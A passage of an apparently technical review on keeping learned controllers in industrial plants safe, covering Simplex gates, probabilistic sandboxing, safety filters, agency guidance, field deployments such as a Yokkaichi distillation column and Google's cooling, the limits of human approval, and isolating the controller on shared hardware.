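### Finding the set for a real plant

For this tank, one line of algebra gives R, but most plants are harder. If the plant's equations and limits are linear, engineers can calculate a fallback controller and its decision rule together by solving a standard matrix problem. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that there is no such direct method for nonlinear plants.

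The traditional approach uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V(z) that the fallback always reduces. Under the fallback, the plant can never leave the set of states where V(z) ≤ c. With the common choice V(z) = zᵀPz, this set is an ellipse, or an ellipsoid in higher dimensions, and checking whether a state lies in it takes a few multiplications. But the whole ellipse has to fit inside the plant's limits, so it leaves out states near the edges from which the fallback could also recover. The gate therefore switches earlier than it needs to.

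In 2011, Bak, Manamcheri, Mitra and Caccamo proposed a less wasteful method in *Sandboxing Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems*. Zhong, Zamani and Caccamo (2021), in *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe it as backward reachability. The calculation starts with the states outside the limits as the forbidden set, adds every state from which the plant could enter that set in one step under the fallback, and repeats until there are no more to add. The remaining states are recoverable, and the set they form can have any shape. In 2014, Bak, Johnson, Caccamo and Sha combined the ellipse with predictions calculated while the system runs, which gave the untrusted controller much more room to operate.

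The gate also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller. If the learned controller regains control as soon as one of its commands passes, it may push the plant back to the edge of R, and the two controllers could alternate every few scans. This switching can make a plant unstable even if each controller alone would keep it stable. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, paired a controller trained by reinforcement learning with a conventional fallback on a delivery robot. The fallback keeps control for a minimum period, called the dwell time, before the learned controller may resume. They also warn that a stable fallback can still be unsafe, because it may overshoot a limit before it settles. They therefore remove every state that breaks a limit from the region where the fallback is stable, and require the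 fallback to keep the robot within what remains.

### A fallback that nobody has verified

A fallback for a complicated plant may itself be too complicated to prove correct. Mehmood and colleagues' black-box Simplex drops the requirement to prove it. The gate checks the fallback's plan on every occasion instead of trusting the fallback in general:

1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback extends it into a plan, a sequence that begins with this command and then tries to bring the plant to a state where it can stay.
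3. The gate predicts the result with a model of the plant. If the plant stays within its limits throughout, and would stay there if the last command were repeated forever, the gate stores the plan and sends its first command.
4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the gate sends the next command from the last plan it stored.

For the tank, a plan could be the learned controller's command followed by 50 scans of closing the valve. Keeping the valve closed forever cannot cause an overflow, but the tank could run dry if a pump keeps drawing from it. A tank with a lower limit therefore needs a plan that also stops the pump.

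The gate starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan. The plant therefore stays within its limits even if both controllers are faulty, as long as the gate and its model are correct. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the learned controller always keeps control if three conditions hold: its commands are always recoverable, the fallback finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan. Few real systems will satisfy all three, so the gate will reject some harmless commands.

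The design was tested on simulated robots and aircraft. In one test, twelve robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side. Their controllers optimised a prediction of the next few seconds, a method that could not guarantee a good answer. The gate rejected a proposed plan 10 times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, against a permitted minimum of 1.7.

The aircraft tests are closer to the present subject because the fallback was a set of neural networks. These compress a collision-avoidance table that had taken up hundreds of gigabytes, and they were designed for two aircraft. When three F-16s converged on one point, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. With the gate, which required 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept them safe, at least 5,342 feet apart, but sent them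 far off course. The gate interfered less and let them come within 1,600 feet. With fifteen aircraft, the gate kept them at least 1,500.5 feet apart. Margins this narrow are possible in a simulation because the gate can predict an aircraft's path with the same equations that move it, but a real plant would need wider ones.

The drawback is a more complicated gate. Mehmood, Bak and colleagues acknowledge in *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, a short account of the same design, that the gate has to verify plans quickly for the system to run smoothly. A gate for the tank's fixed trigger needs one comparison, which an engineer can check by eye, whereas a gate that simulates the plant is a substantial program that someone has to trust.

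### When disturbances are random

The definition of R requires the fallback to cope with every possible disturbance. If disturbances have no upper bound, R may be empty, because a large enough one could always push the plant over its limit. Zhong and colleagues' Safe-visor architecture replaces the absolute guarantee with a probabilistic one. The engineer chooses ρ, the highest acceptable probability that the plant leaves its limits within a fixed period.

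The fallback, which they call the safety advisor, has no task except keeping the plant within its limits. To design it, they divide the plant's states into small cells and work backwards from the end of the period, finding the command for each cell that makes leaving the limits least likely. While the plant runs, the gate accepts the untrusted controller's command only if

q₁ · q₂ · … · qₖ · (1 − r(zₖ, uₖ)) ≥ 1 − ρ.

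Here qₜ is the model's probability that the plant would stay within its limits after the command at step t − 1. r is the probability that the plant leaves those limits later in the period if the gate accepts uₖ now and the fallback makes every decision after that. Each risky command lowers the product, so the rule allows less risk for the commands that follow.

Zhong and colleagues simulated two cases a million times each. In one, a heater had to keep a room between 19 and 21 °C for six hours, with ρ = 1%, and the untrusted controller always left the heater off. In the other, a traffic light had to keep traffic density on a stretch of road below a limit for more than 13 hours, with ρ = 0.05%, and the untrusted controller alternated between red and green.

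| | Room heating | Traffic light |
|---|---|---|
| Runs within limits, untrusted controller alone | 0% | 0% |
| Runs within limits, with the gate | 99.02% | 99.958% |
| Runs within limits, fallback alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Untrusted commands accepted | 19.12% | 8.51% |

The gate met its target in both cases, and its check took about 33 microseconds on a desktop computer. Both untrusted controllers were deliberately bad, and they were fixed rather than learned. This made the test hard for the gate, but it shows little about how the gate would treat a competent network.

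The guarantee also covers only one period. A plant that used up a 1% budget every six hours would leave its limits about 15 times a year, which may be acceptable for room temperature but not for boiler pressure. To have only one excursion in a century, an engineer would need a budget about 1,500 times smaller, and would have to know the probability of very rare disturbances accurately enough to justify it.

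Two later papers extended the method. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) covers rules about the order of events as well as fixed limits. *Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Games* (2022) adds a second player, whose choices the controller cannot influence, and applies the method to a physical test-bed.

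### Several fallbacks

A single fallback has to be a compromise, because a slow, careful controller can recover from more states but a fast one brings the plant back sooner. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) gives the gate several fallbacks, each with its own recoverable set. The gate accepts a command if at least one fallback could recover from the resulting state. Once a fallback has taken over, the gate can switch to a faster one as soon as the plant enters the faster one's recoverable set.

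They tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They calculated the recoverable sets beforehand for different degrees of bend in the path, which took about 100 minutes per fallback. While the robot drives, the gate uses only the sets that match the bend ahead, so a tight curve elsewhere on the route doesn't make the gate stricter on a straight stretch.

In an idealized simulation, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. In 1,000 runs with each arrangement of fallbacks, the robot never went more than 1 m from the path. When the gate intervened, the robot was on average 0.439 m from the path with two fallbacks, compared with 0.406 m and 0.392 m with either fallback alone. Having two fallbacks therefore gave the main controller slightly more freedom.

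The physical robot did much worse at first. The gate predicted one control period (50 ms) ahead, which had been enough in the idealized simulation, but the real robot's largest deviations were between 5 and 11 m. Predicting ten periods ahead kept the robot within the 1 m limit with either fallback alone, but with both fallbacks it still exceeded the limit three times, by up to 11 cm. With fifteen periods, no deviation reached 0.7 m. The calculations had assumed that the robot responds to commands instantly and its wheels never slip, an error similar to leaving the closing time out of the tank calculation. The researchers corrected for this by lengthening the prediction until the violations stopped, rather than with a new proof.

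They then let a neural network drive the robot after training it to imitate recordings of a person steering. With a gate lookahead of twelve periods, the network completed three runs on an urban track and never strayed more than 0.42 m. Excluding the start and end of the route, the fallbacks took over about once per run, for roughly a second. Three runs are very few, but they show that a Simplex gate can supervise a learned controller on real hardware without taking over most of the driving.

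### Switching compared with small corrections

Handing the whole plant to a fallback is a drastic response to a command that is only slightly wrong. A safety filter changes the command as little as possible instead. In each scan it solves

vₖ = the v that minimises ‖v − uₖ‖², subject to B(F(zₖ, v, w)) ≥ (1 − γ) · B(zₖ) for every allowed disturbance w.

B is a control barrier function, which measures how much margin the plant has left. It is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the margin that one scan may use. If uₖ satisfies the condition, the filter does not change it.

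For the tank, the margin could be B = 2.0 − L − 0.05a². Suppose γ = 0.1 and there is no output delay. With the valve fully open, the level rises 2 mm per scan, so the filter first acts when the margin falls below 20 mm, at a level of 1.93 m. It closes the valve gently at first, then faster as the margin shrinks. The Simplex gate would not act until 1.946 m and would then close the valve at full speed. A smaller γ makes the filter smoother but also more conservative, because it intervenes earlier. An unnecessarily small recoverable set makes Simplex conservative in the same way.

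Filters suit plants where many slightly different commands are safe and a sudden change is harmful. But they have weaknesses that lead Jäger and colleagues to prefer Simplex. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations in a measurement can turn the constraint on and off from one scan to the next. The valve then jerks back and forth, or chatters, and wears out. Simplex can chatter too if it hands control back at the edge, so it waits until the plant is well inside the recoverable set or until a dwell time has passed.

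A worse problem is that the optimisation has no solution when no command satisfies the constraint, for instance because an actuator has reached its limit or two constraints conflict. For plants with difficult nonlinear equations, the solver may also miss a solution that exists, or find it too late. Mehmood and colleagues use this comparison to argue for their own design, which still has a stored plan when an optimisation fails. An engineer could also use both methods, with a filter for ordinary corrections and a fallback for scans in which the filter finds no answer.

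Another option is to blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the plant approaches a limit. This produces smooth movements but can be dangerous: if the learned controller steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, averaging their commands steers straight into it. Jäger and colleagues note that blended control is hard to prove safe because commands can cancel out in this way.

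### Plants with no quick safe state

The tank is an easy case because closing one valve makes it safe. Some chemical reactions release heat, and the heat makes them faster. Closing the feed valve does not stop such a reaction, because the material already in the vessel keeps reacting.

Suppose a reactor is at 90 °C and must stay below 150 °C, and its unreacted material would raise the temperature by another 70 °C if cooling were lost. The temperature is 60 °C below its limit, but if cooling failed, a fallback that only shuts off the feed could not prevent it from reaching 160 °C. The gate should have acted earlier, while the unreacted material could still raise the temperature by less than 60 °C. That requires an estimate of how much material has yet to react, which a temperature sensor alone does not provide. A fallback that also controls the cooling could recover from more states, but it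 might have to run for hours and would depend on pumps and a supply of cold water.

Supporters of Simplex can reply that the definition of R does not require the plant to stop. For plants that do not fail safely, Sha and colleagues added a trusted "safety unit", through which all the untrusted programs in a subsystem must communicate with the outside. Aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so the first stored plan in the F-16 tests had them all circle indefinitely. For other plants, Mehmood and colleagues suggest steering the plant towards an operating point around which a simple controller is provably stable, and holding it there. In a reactor this might mean a moderate temperature with the feed closed and the cooling on.

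The reply succeeds only where such a holding state exists and the fallback can reach it with equipment that will be working at the time. If there is no such state, R is empty and the gate has to refuse every command. The plant would then need different equipment, such as a tank of cold liquid to quench the reaction, before a learned controller could run it on these terms. Where a holding state exists but takes skill to reach, the fallback may become nearly as complicated as the controller it backs up and lose the advantage of simplicity.

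### Fallbacks that take over too often

A safe plant may still gain nothing from its learned controller. In the traffic simulation, the gate rejected more than 91% of the untrusted commands, so the fallback was effectively in control. If a learned controller saved 5% of a plant's energy when in control, but was in control only a fifth of the time, the saving would be about 1%, before subtracting losses from frequent switching. The best operating point is often close to a limit, where a conservative gate intervenes most.

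Much of the work since 2011 has tried to solve this problem by enlarging the recoverable set. The tank's set grew when the gate took account of the valve's position, and the robot's grew with a second fallback and knowledge of the path ahead. Engineers can also train the learned controller with the gate in place and penalize refused commands, which encourages it to stay away from the edge of the set. How often the gate intervenes then depends on the network's quality as well as the gate, which may be why the imitation-trained robot needed so few takeovers.

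A takeover also costs much less than a shutdown if the fallback can continue production. The plant's previous controller is a natural candidate because it already makes an acceptable product, although engineers would still have to work out its recoverable set. Before they give the learned controller any authority, they can estimate how often the fallback would take over. When Sha and colleagues replace a program in a running system, the new program first receives live inputs while the system monitors its outputs without using them. During this stage, a gate could count the commands it would have refused. The count would probably be too low, because the previous controller keeps the plant in familiar states and the learned controller would take it into unfamiliar ones once in charge.

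## The case for keeping learned models out of direct control

A gate and a fallback controller are both designed for a plant that a learned model commands. A more cautious position is that the model should only forecast, detect faults and make suggestions, while a person or conventional code controls the plant. A bad suggestion then causes harm only if that person or code acts on it.

### What the security agencies advise

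The most official statement of this position is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which advises owners of critical infrastructure on adding AI to the computers that run physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from North America, Europe and New Zealand. The advice is voluntary. On control, it recommends that owners:

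- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the decision;
- make sure any process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual operation, and decide in advance when it should;
- prefer designs that push data out of the plant network to the AI system, so that the AI system needs no standing access to the network;
- set safe operating bounds for equipment, which also help operators notice when a model's behaviour drifts.

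Pushing data outwards affects a learned controller the most. If data can only leave the plant network, a model outside it cannot send commands back the same way, so a person has to read the model's advice and enter it. The agencies recommend this mainly to keep intruders out, but it also protects the plant from a faulty model. It does not affect a model that already runs inside the PLC.

The guidance says to "limit" active control, not to ban it, and it includes advice for AI that does act on the plant, such as adding safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors. A summary by the NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, calls for a human in the loop only for critical decisions.

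Its firmest warning concerns large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. It says that AI "such as LLMs" "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant, because it can invent plausible but false information. It says only that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. The warning about language models is weak evidence against a small network with fixed weights that turns a dozen measurements into a valve position. Such a network doesn't invent text, and it normally returns the same output for the same input, though it can still be badly wrong in a situation that its training did not cover.

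According to the guidance, some modern PLCs already run lightweight, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies, balancing loads and maintaining a known safe state. Balancing loads and maintaining a safe state are close to control.

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) also provides direct evidence for caution. It reports the results of moving a learned controller from a simulator to a real industrial energy system with combined heat and power units and storage.

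| | Conventional rules, simulated | Learned controller, simulated | Conventional rules, real | Learned controller, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in supply (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The learned controller did better on both cost and deviation over 90 simulated days but worse on both over three real days, even though the researchers had calibrated the simulator. In such a short trial, the difference in cost could easily be chance, but the tripled deviation is harder to explain that way.

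### A simulation gate before every action

Siemens takes an intermediate view, in which AI may act on the plant but only through a check. OEM Magazine's *Siemens* (2026) reports a keynote at the Automate trade show in which Annemarie Breu, a Siemens manager, said that every AI suggestion should pass a simulation or a policy gate before it takes effect. She described a simulation based on physics and chemistry that runs the suggestion a few steps ahead, then accepts or rejects it before it reaches the control layer. Only one AI at a time may write to the controller, and the software presents decisions to a human operator.

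This view comes from a vendor that sells the simulation software and computers such a gate would need, and the magazine's report includes no test of one. The proposed gate is similar to those already described, but simulating a few steps ahead is a weaker check than confirming that a fallback could still recover the plant.

Breu compared the gate to a fail-safe input module, which reads an emergency-stop button through two independent channels so that one broken wire cannot disable the button. The comparison holds only if the model and the simulation fail independently. A controller trained in a simulator learns that simulator's errors, and a gate that uses the same simulator will approve the resulting mistakes. In the energy system, such a gate would probably have accepted many of the commands that worked badly in reality. A separately built simulation, or plain limits on measured values,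 would be a better second channel.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for data centres. It uses a safety filter to correct forbidden actions, and it tests whole control policies in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the site, before they run the real equipment. Testing in advance adds no delay during operation, but it cannot cover a fault that first appears while the equipment is running.

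### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

Some plants have gone further and let learned controllers act directly. One, in Yokkaichi, Japan, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber and belonged to JSR before becoming part of ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa (2022) announced with JSR that a reinforcement-learning controller it developed had run part of a distillation column there for 35 days without a break, from 17 January to 21 February 2022.

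The controller set two valves that supply waste heat to the column. It had to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, since steam makes up any shortfall. Changes in the weather disturb the process, and conventional automatic control had not handled them, so operators had been setting both valves by hand.

The companies gave the controller authority in stages. It learned in a simulator that engineers had built from the plant's design data. They then checked its behaviour against past records and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated case study, operators at this stage typed the controller's valve settings into the control system. Cautious engineers would make this advisory arrangement permanent, but the companies used it as a stage of testing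 before they let the controller set the valves directly.

After it took over, the controller worked through the plant's ordinary control system. The existing interlocks and emergency shutdown stayed in place, and the companies had planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Operators could stop it and return to normal operation. The model in use keeps the level within 5% of the target. Yokogawa's accounts do not mention a fallback controller with a calculated recoverable set, so the protection came from the existing safety equipment and people.

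ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, that "no problems were observed", and that it used 40% less steam than manual control. The two companies produced these figures themselves. The 40% saving is relative to the steam that operators had previously used to hold the level, not the whole plant's steam use.

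The controller is apparently still running. A Yokogawa slide deck (Chai, 2026, in *From Automation to Autonomy*) reports three years of full operation and repeats the 40% figure. It also lists zero model changes, yet says the model "learned new process dynamics" after a plant modification in the second year. Either the weights stayed fixed and the network tolerated the modification without learning, or they changed and the checks made before the first deployment no longer covered the network in use.

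In October 2025 Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated controllers of the same type were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa again trained them in a simulator and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In the first results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

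### Cooling at Google and in two buildings

Google's data centres also moved from advice to control. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, its AI laboratory, introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that was applying the settings itself by 2018. Every five minutes, the newer system collects readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety constraints.

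The system runs in the cloud, so its commands enter the data centre over a network, the kind of access the 2025 guidance discourages. A local control system checks each command against its own constraints before carrying it out. The cloud system also discards actions its networks are uncertain about. If the cloud system violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state, and operators can return to the conventional rules at any time. Google deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, even though this reduced the savings.

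Gamble and Gao report that energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when the controller launched and about 30% below that level nine months later. Google made the measurement, and a comparison with the past cannot separate the controller's effect from other changes at the sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's earlier claim of a 40% saving from the 2016 recommendations was criticized for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

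A later trial gives much better evidence, although the companies involved were still assessing their own product. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane ran a similar algorithm on the cooling plants of a university and a mixed-use building. The learned controller and Trane's conventional one ran on alternate days for three months. The researchers discarded data from the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

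The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The software could guarantee the 59 by never proposing an action that broke one. It could only predict the other 24, so it considered an action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction of ten networks for the reading, σ measures how much they disagree, u is the limit and α sets how cautious to be. Both controllers still broke some of these limits some of the time, partly because people had set a few of them too tightly. Control returned to the conventional system automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if it found no permitted action. Either company could also switch it off, and a Trane operator then had to switch it back on by hand.

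The researchers retrained the networks every day, and the controller used about 5% of its decisions to try promising actions and learn from the results. The weights therefore kept changing, which made the networks harder to test than ones with fixed weights. The constraints and the hand-back rules had to contain the controller despite these changes.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this trial as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. The survey does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe its algorithm as reinforcement learning. The label hardly matters for containment, because trained networks determined the commands in either case.

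These deployments show that a learned controller can run equipment for months or years when older protection stays in place. They also follow much of the agencies' advice, because each site had operating bounds and a way back to conventional or manual control. But the processes are slow: Google's system acts every five minutes, and a column's liquid level changes slowly enough for operators to respond. The deployments therefore don't show that a learned controller can safely run a press or a motor that can do damage within a few scans.

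### Human approval as a safeguard

A person cannot approve commands at the speed of a scan cycle. A controller with a 10 ms cycle produces 100 sets of outputs a second, so an operator who needs five seconds to judge one set would fall 500 scans behind. People can only supervise at that speed, and CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

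People can approve decisions made every few minutes, but the work is tedious. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 proposals a day, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take 2.4 hours. Google's operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and Gamble and Gao say this feedback led to direct control.

The plant also keeps changing while a person decides whether to approve a command. As in the conveyor-restart experiments, the controller therefore has to check the command again in the scan that executes it, even if the person has approved it.

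Human approval also becomes a weaker safeguard as operators get used to the controller. During the 35-day test at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. In the later case study, plant staff rated its reliability at 100%. Their confidence may be justified, but it would make them poor at catching a rare mistake. If one proposal in 100,000 is dangerous, an operator who sees 288 a day will approve good ones for almost a year, on average, before seeing a bad one.

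The agencies' guidance also warns that heavy reliance on AI can reduce oversight, lead operators to miss safety information that the AI has missed, and erode the skills they need to run equipment manually. The loss of skill is a particular concern at Yokkaichi. Conventional automation had failed to control those two valves, so an operator has to set them by hand if the AI is switched off. Operators lose most of their practice at this while the AI controls the valves successfully.

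Even an attentive operator may lack the information to judge an unusual command. In one building that Luo and colleagues studied, the chilled water supply had to stay at or below 45 °F. The learned controller learned to set a chiller to 47 °F, because the chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main supply sensor and the supply would still be at 45 °F. An operator who compared 47 °F with the limit might well have refused this harmless command. But if a technician later corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water at 47 °F, and an operator used to accepting that setting would be inclined to approve it.

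Unlike a gate, people can use information the controller lacks. The guidance suggests training staff to check AI outputs against vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. An operator who hears a pump running dry can intervene even when a stuck level sensor is giving both the model and the gate a false reading. People can also notice dangers that no rule covers. They are therefore more useful for infrequent decisions, such as installing a retrained model, widening its limits or restoring its authority after a fault, than for approving a stream of routine commands, a task that bores people and that a gate can do.

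### Records that would settle the dispute

Both sides have very little published operating data to argue from. The phrase "No problems were observed" leaves unclear what would have counted as a problem, and three years at one plant could not rule out a serious one anyway. If incidents happen at random at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Three years without an incident therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one a year. Showing at the same confidence that incidents happen less than once a century would take about 300 incident-free years, so the data would have to come from many similar plants.

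Refused commands and hand-backs should be much more common than incidents, so they would provide evidence sooner. A useful record from a plant under direct learned control would give:

- the hours the learned controller was in charge, and the number of commands it proposed;
- how many commands the gate refused or changed, and under which rule;
- every return to conventional or manual control, with its cause;
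- every interlock trip, shutdown and incident, with the same counts for periods under the previous controller;
- every change to the model or its limits.

Luo and colleagues come closest to publishing a record of refusals and interlock trips. They report how often each controller satisfied each constraint on sensor readings, and they list the reasons for hand-backs but do not count them. If an operator's record showed many refusals or more interlock trips than before, the agencies' caution would look justified. If records from many plants showed few refusals and no increase in trips, a general preference for human approval would be hard to defend, at least for slow processes.

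Operators can gather some evidence about a model before it controls anything. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for data-centre cooling, describes a "shadow mode", much like the monitoring stage that Sha and colleagues used before giving a new program control. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning rarely reaches production in safety-critical settings because operators have no deployment criteria with statistical risk guarantees. It proposes a test that ends in a decision to deploy, abstain or reject, with conventional control as the fallback. The value of such a test depends on which operating conditions it samples.

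Human approval needs its own test, which a plant could run cheaply during the advisory stage. Engineers would mix a few bad suggestions into the model's real ones and count how many the operators approved, with a downstream block to keep the bad ones from reaching the equipment. Repeating the test after six months would show whether operators had started approving suggestions out of habit.

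## Whether the learned controller and its checks can share one computer

A gate protects the plant only if the learned controller cannot damage, delay or bypass it. On a shared computer, a programming error in the controller could overwrite the gate's limits, or a long calculation could leave the gate no time to run.

Engineers disagree about how much separation the learned controller and its checks need. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, run a neural network and its safety monitor on one chip and use software to keep them apart. They argue that a second computer would add too much bulk, weight and power use for some autonomous machines, but Lanotte and colleagues require a physically separate device for their enforcers. *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) describes how Simplex moved towards separate hardware. In early versions,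 both controllers and the gate were programs on one computer, so the plant's safety also depended on the operating system. A later version moved the gate and the fallback to their own chip.

The argument about size and weight is weaker in a factory, where a control cabinet usually has room for a second computer. But a second computer still costs money, needs wiring and maintenance, and can break down.

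### Memory, time and access to the outputs

*SP-IMPact* (2025), a study of computers divided between several systems, defines spatial isolation as preventing one system from reaching the memory and processors assigned to another, and temporal isolation as preventing one system's work from upsetting another's timing. A plant also needs isolation of inputs and outputs, so that the learned module can reach an actuator only through the gate.

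A method can provide one of these without the others. For example, a module confined to its own memory may still occupy the processor for too long, and one with a strict time limit may still be able to write directly to a valve. The main methods differ in how they isolate the module and in what must work correctly for the isolation to hold.

| Method | What protects the gate's memory | What protects the gate's timing | What has to work correctly |
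|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processes | Memory-protection hardware, set up by the operating system | The operating system's scheduler | The operating system and its drivers |
| WebAssembly | Checks on every memory access | Priorities and an instruction budget | The WebAssembly runtime and the system beneath it |
| Hypervisor partitions | Memory assigned to each partition | Separate processor cores and limits on shared hardware | The hypervisor and the chip |
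| Trusted execution environment | A secure state built into the processor | A timer that the secure code controls | The processor and the secure code |
| Independent device | Separate memory | A separate processor | The device and its link to the controller |

### Separate processes

An operating system gives each running program, or process, its own region of memory, and hardware in the processor blocks access to anything outside it. A process can use a device only through the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, so the kernel can block the learned controller from using the outputs. The scheduler can also give the gate a higher priority than the learned controller. If the learned controller's process crashes, the gate keeps running.

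An isolated process takes longer to switch an output because it has to go through the kernel. In *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers*, Seidler, Krause and Ulbrich (2025) measured this on a small 48 MHz processor running Zephyr, an operating system for embedded devices. Switching an output pin on and off took 4 µs from inside the kernel and 38 µs from an isolated process. One such exchange per 10 ms scan would add only 34 µs, about 0.3% of the cycle.

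The larger drawback is how much code has to be correct. A fault in the kernel, or in a driver that runs inside it, can make both the module and the gate fail, and a general-purpose kernel such as Linux contains millions of lines of code.

### A WebAssembly module inside the scan

WebAssembly is a portable instruction format, first designed for web browsers, that runs inside a program called a runtime. A WebAssembly module refers to its memory by offsets from zero, and the runtime checks that every offset falls within the module's own block, so the module cannot address memory outside it. *Exploring the Use of WebAssembly in HPC* (Chadha, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) explains that a module cannot perform input or output by default. It can only call functions that the host, the program around it, supplies.

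A learned controller that receives its measurements before it starts needs no such functions. One scan could then run as follows:

1. The PLC latches its inputs, and the host copies the ones the network needs into the module's memory.
2. The host sets an instruction budget and starts the module.
3. The module computes its commands and writes them to an agreed place in its own memory.
4. If the module finishes, the host copies the proposed commands into the gate's memory. If the budget runs out first, the runtime stops the module and the host discards whatever it has written.
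5. The gate checks the proposed commands against the original latched inputs and sends either those commands or the fallback's to the process image.

If the module corrupts its copy of the inputs, the gate is unaffected because it uses the original. After stopping the module partway through a calculation, the host should restart it from a clean state, because values left over from that calculation could make its next answer wrong.

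*Enabling Real-Time Programmability for RAN Functions* (2026) describes such a budget, known as gas, for third-party programs in mobile-phone networks. Each instruction uses a fixed amount of gas, and code added to the module before it runs subtracts these amounts from the budget. This suits neural networks with fixed weights, because many of them perform nearly the same calculation every time. A network with 4 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 1 output needs 4 × 128 + 128 = 640 multiplications for every answer, so an engineer can set the budget only slightly above normal use. The budget limits instructions rather than time, so to guarantee a time limit, someone also has to establish the longest time an instruction can take. If that is 0.2 µs, a module allowed 20,000 instructions will stop within 4 ms.

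Seidler and colleagues built something close to this for PLCs, though they tested it with device drivers, not neural networks. They wanted to let plant operators add software modules to a PLC without changing the manufacturer's certified code. The manufacturer lists in advance which hardware registers a module may use, and the host checks every access against the list. One register often controls several output pins, so the host also masks the bits that the module may not change. When a device sends data, the host can copy it into the module's memory, and the module works on the copy.

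Priorities keep the module from delaying the manufacturer's code, which can always interrupt it. Even when a new device needs an immediate response, the host reads the data itself, and the module processes it later at a lower priority. The host's urgent part took less than 25 µs. If the module ran that part itself, a simple error could hang the whole controller, because nothing can interrupt the processor at that point.

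Priorities stop a runaway module from delaying the gate, but they do not end the module's calculation. A controller that needs an answer in every scan therefore also needs the time budget.

The speed of this arrangement depends on whether engineers trust the runtime enough to run it inside the kernel. There, the fastest version switched a pin considerably faster than an ordinary isolated process could. When the researchers put the runtime in its own isolated process, in case it contained errors, every version was slower than an isolated process without the runtime. Among modules that drove a serial bus themselves, none exceeded 71% of the intended data rate with the runtime in the kernel and no extra hardware help. This shortfall matters less for a learned controller that exchanges a few numbers per scan.

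The network's slower execution is a bigger problem. Seidler and colleagues used an interpreter, which carries out the module's instructions one at a time, because researchers can verify interpreters mathematically. Interpreters on microcontrollers typically make a program more than ten times slower. At that rate, a network that takes 2 ms in ordinary machine code would need over 20 ms, which is more than two 10 ms scans. Compiling the module in advance can cut the slowdown to as little as 14%, but then the isolation also depends on the compiler, and verifying such compilers is still an open problem. WebAssembly with an interpreter is therefore practical mainly for very small networks or slow processes. *WebAssembly Based Portable and Secure Sensor Interface for Internet of Things* (2026) provides an open-source runtime with sensor access for the same family of small processors, which an engineer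 could build on.

### Partitions under a hypervisor

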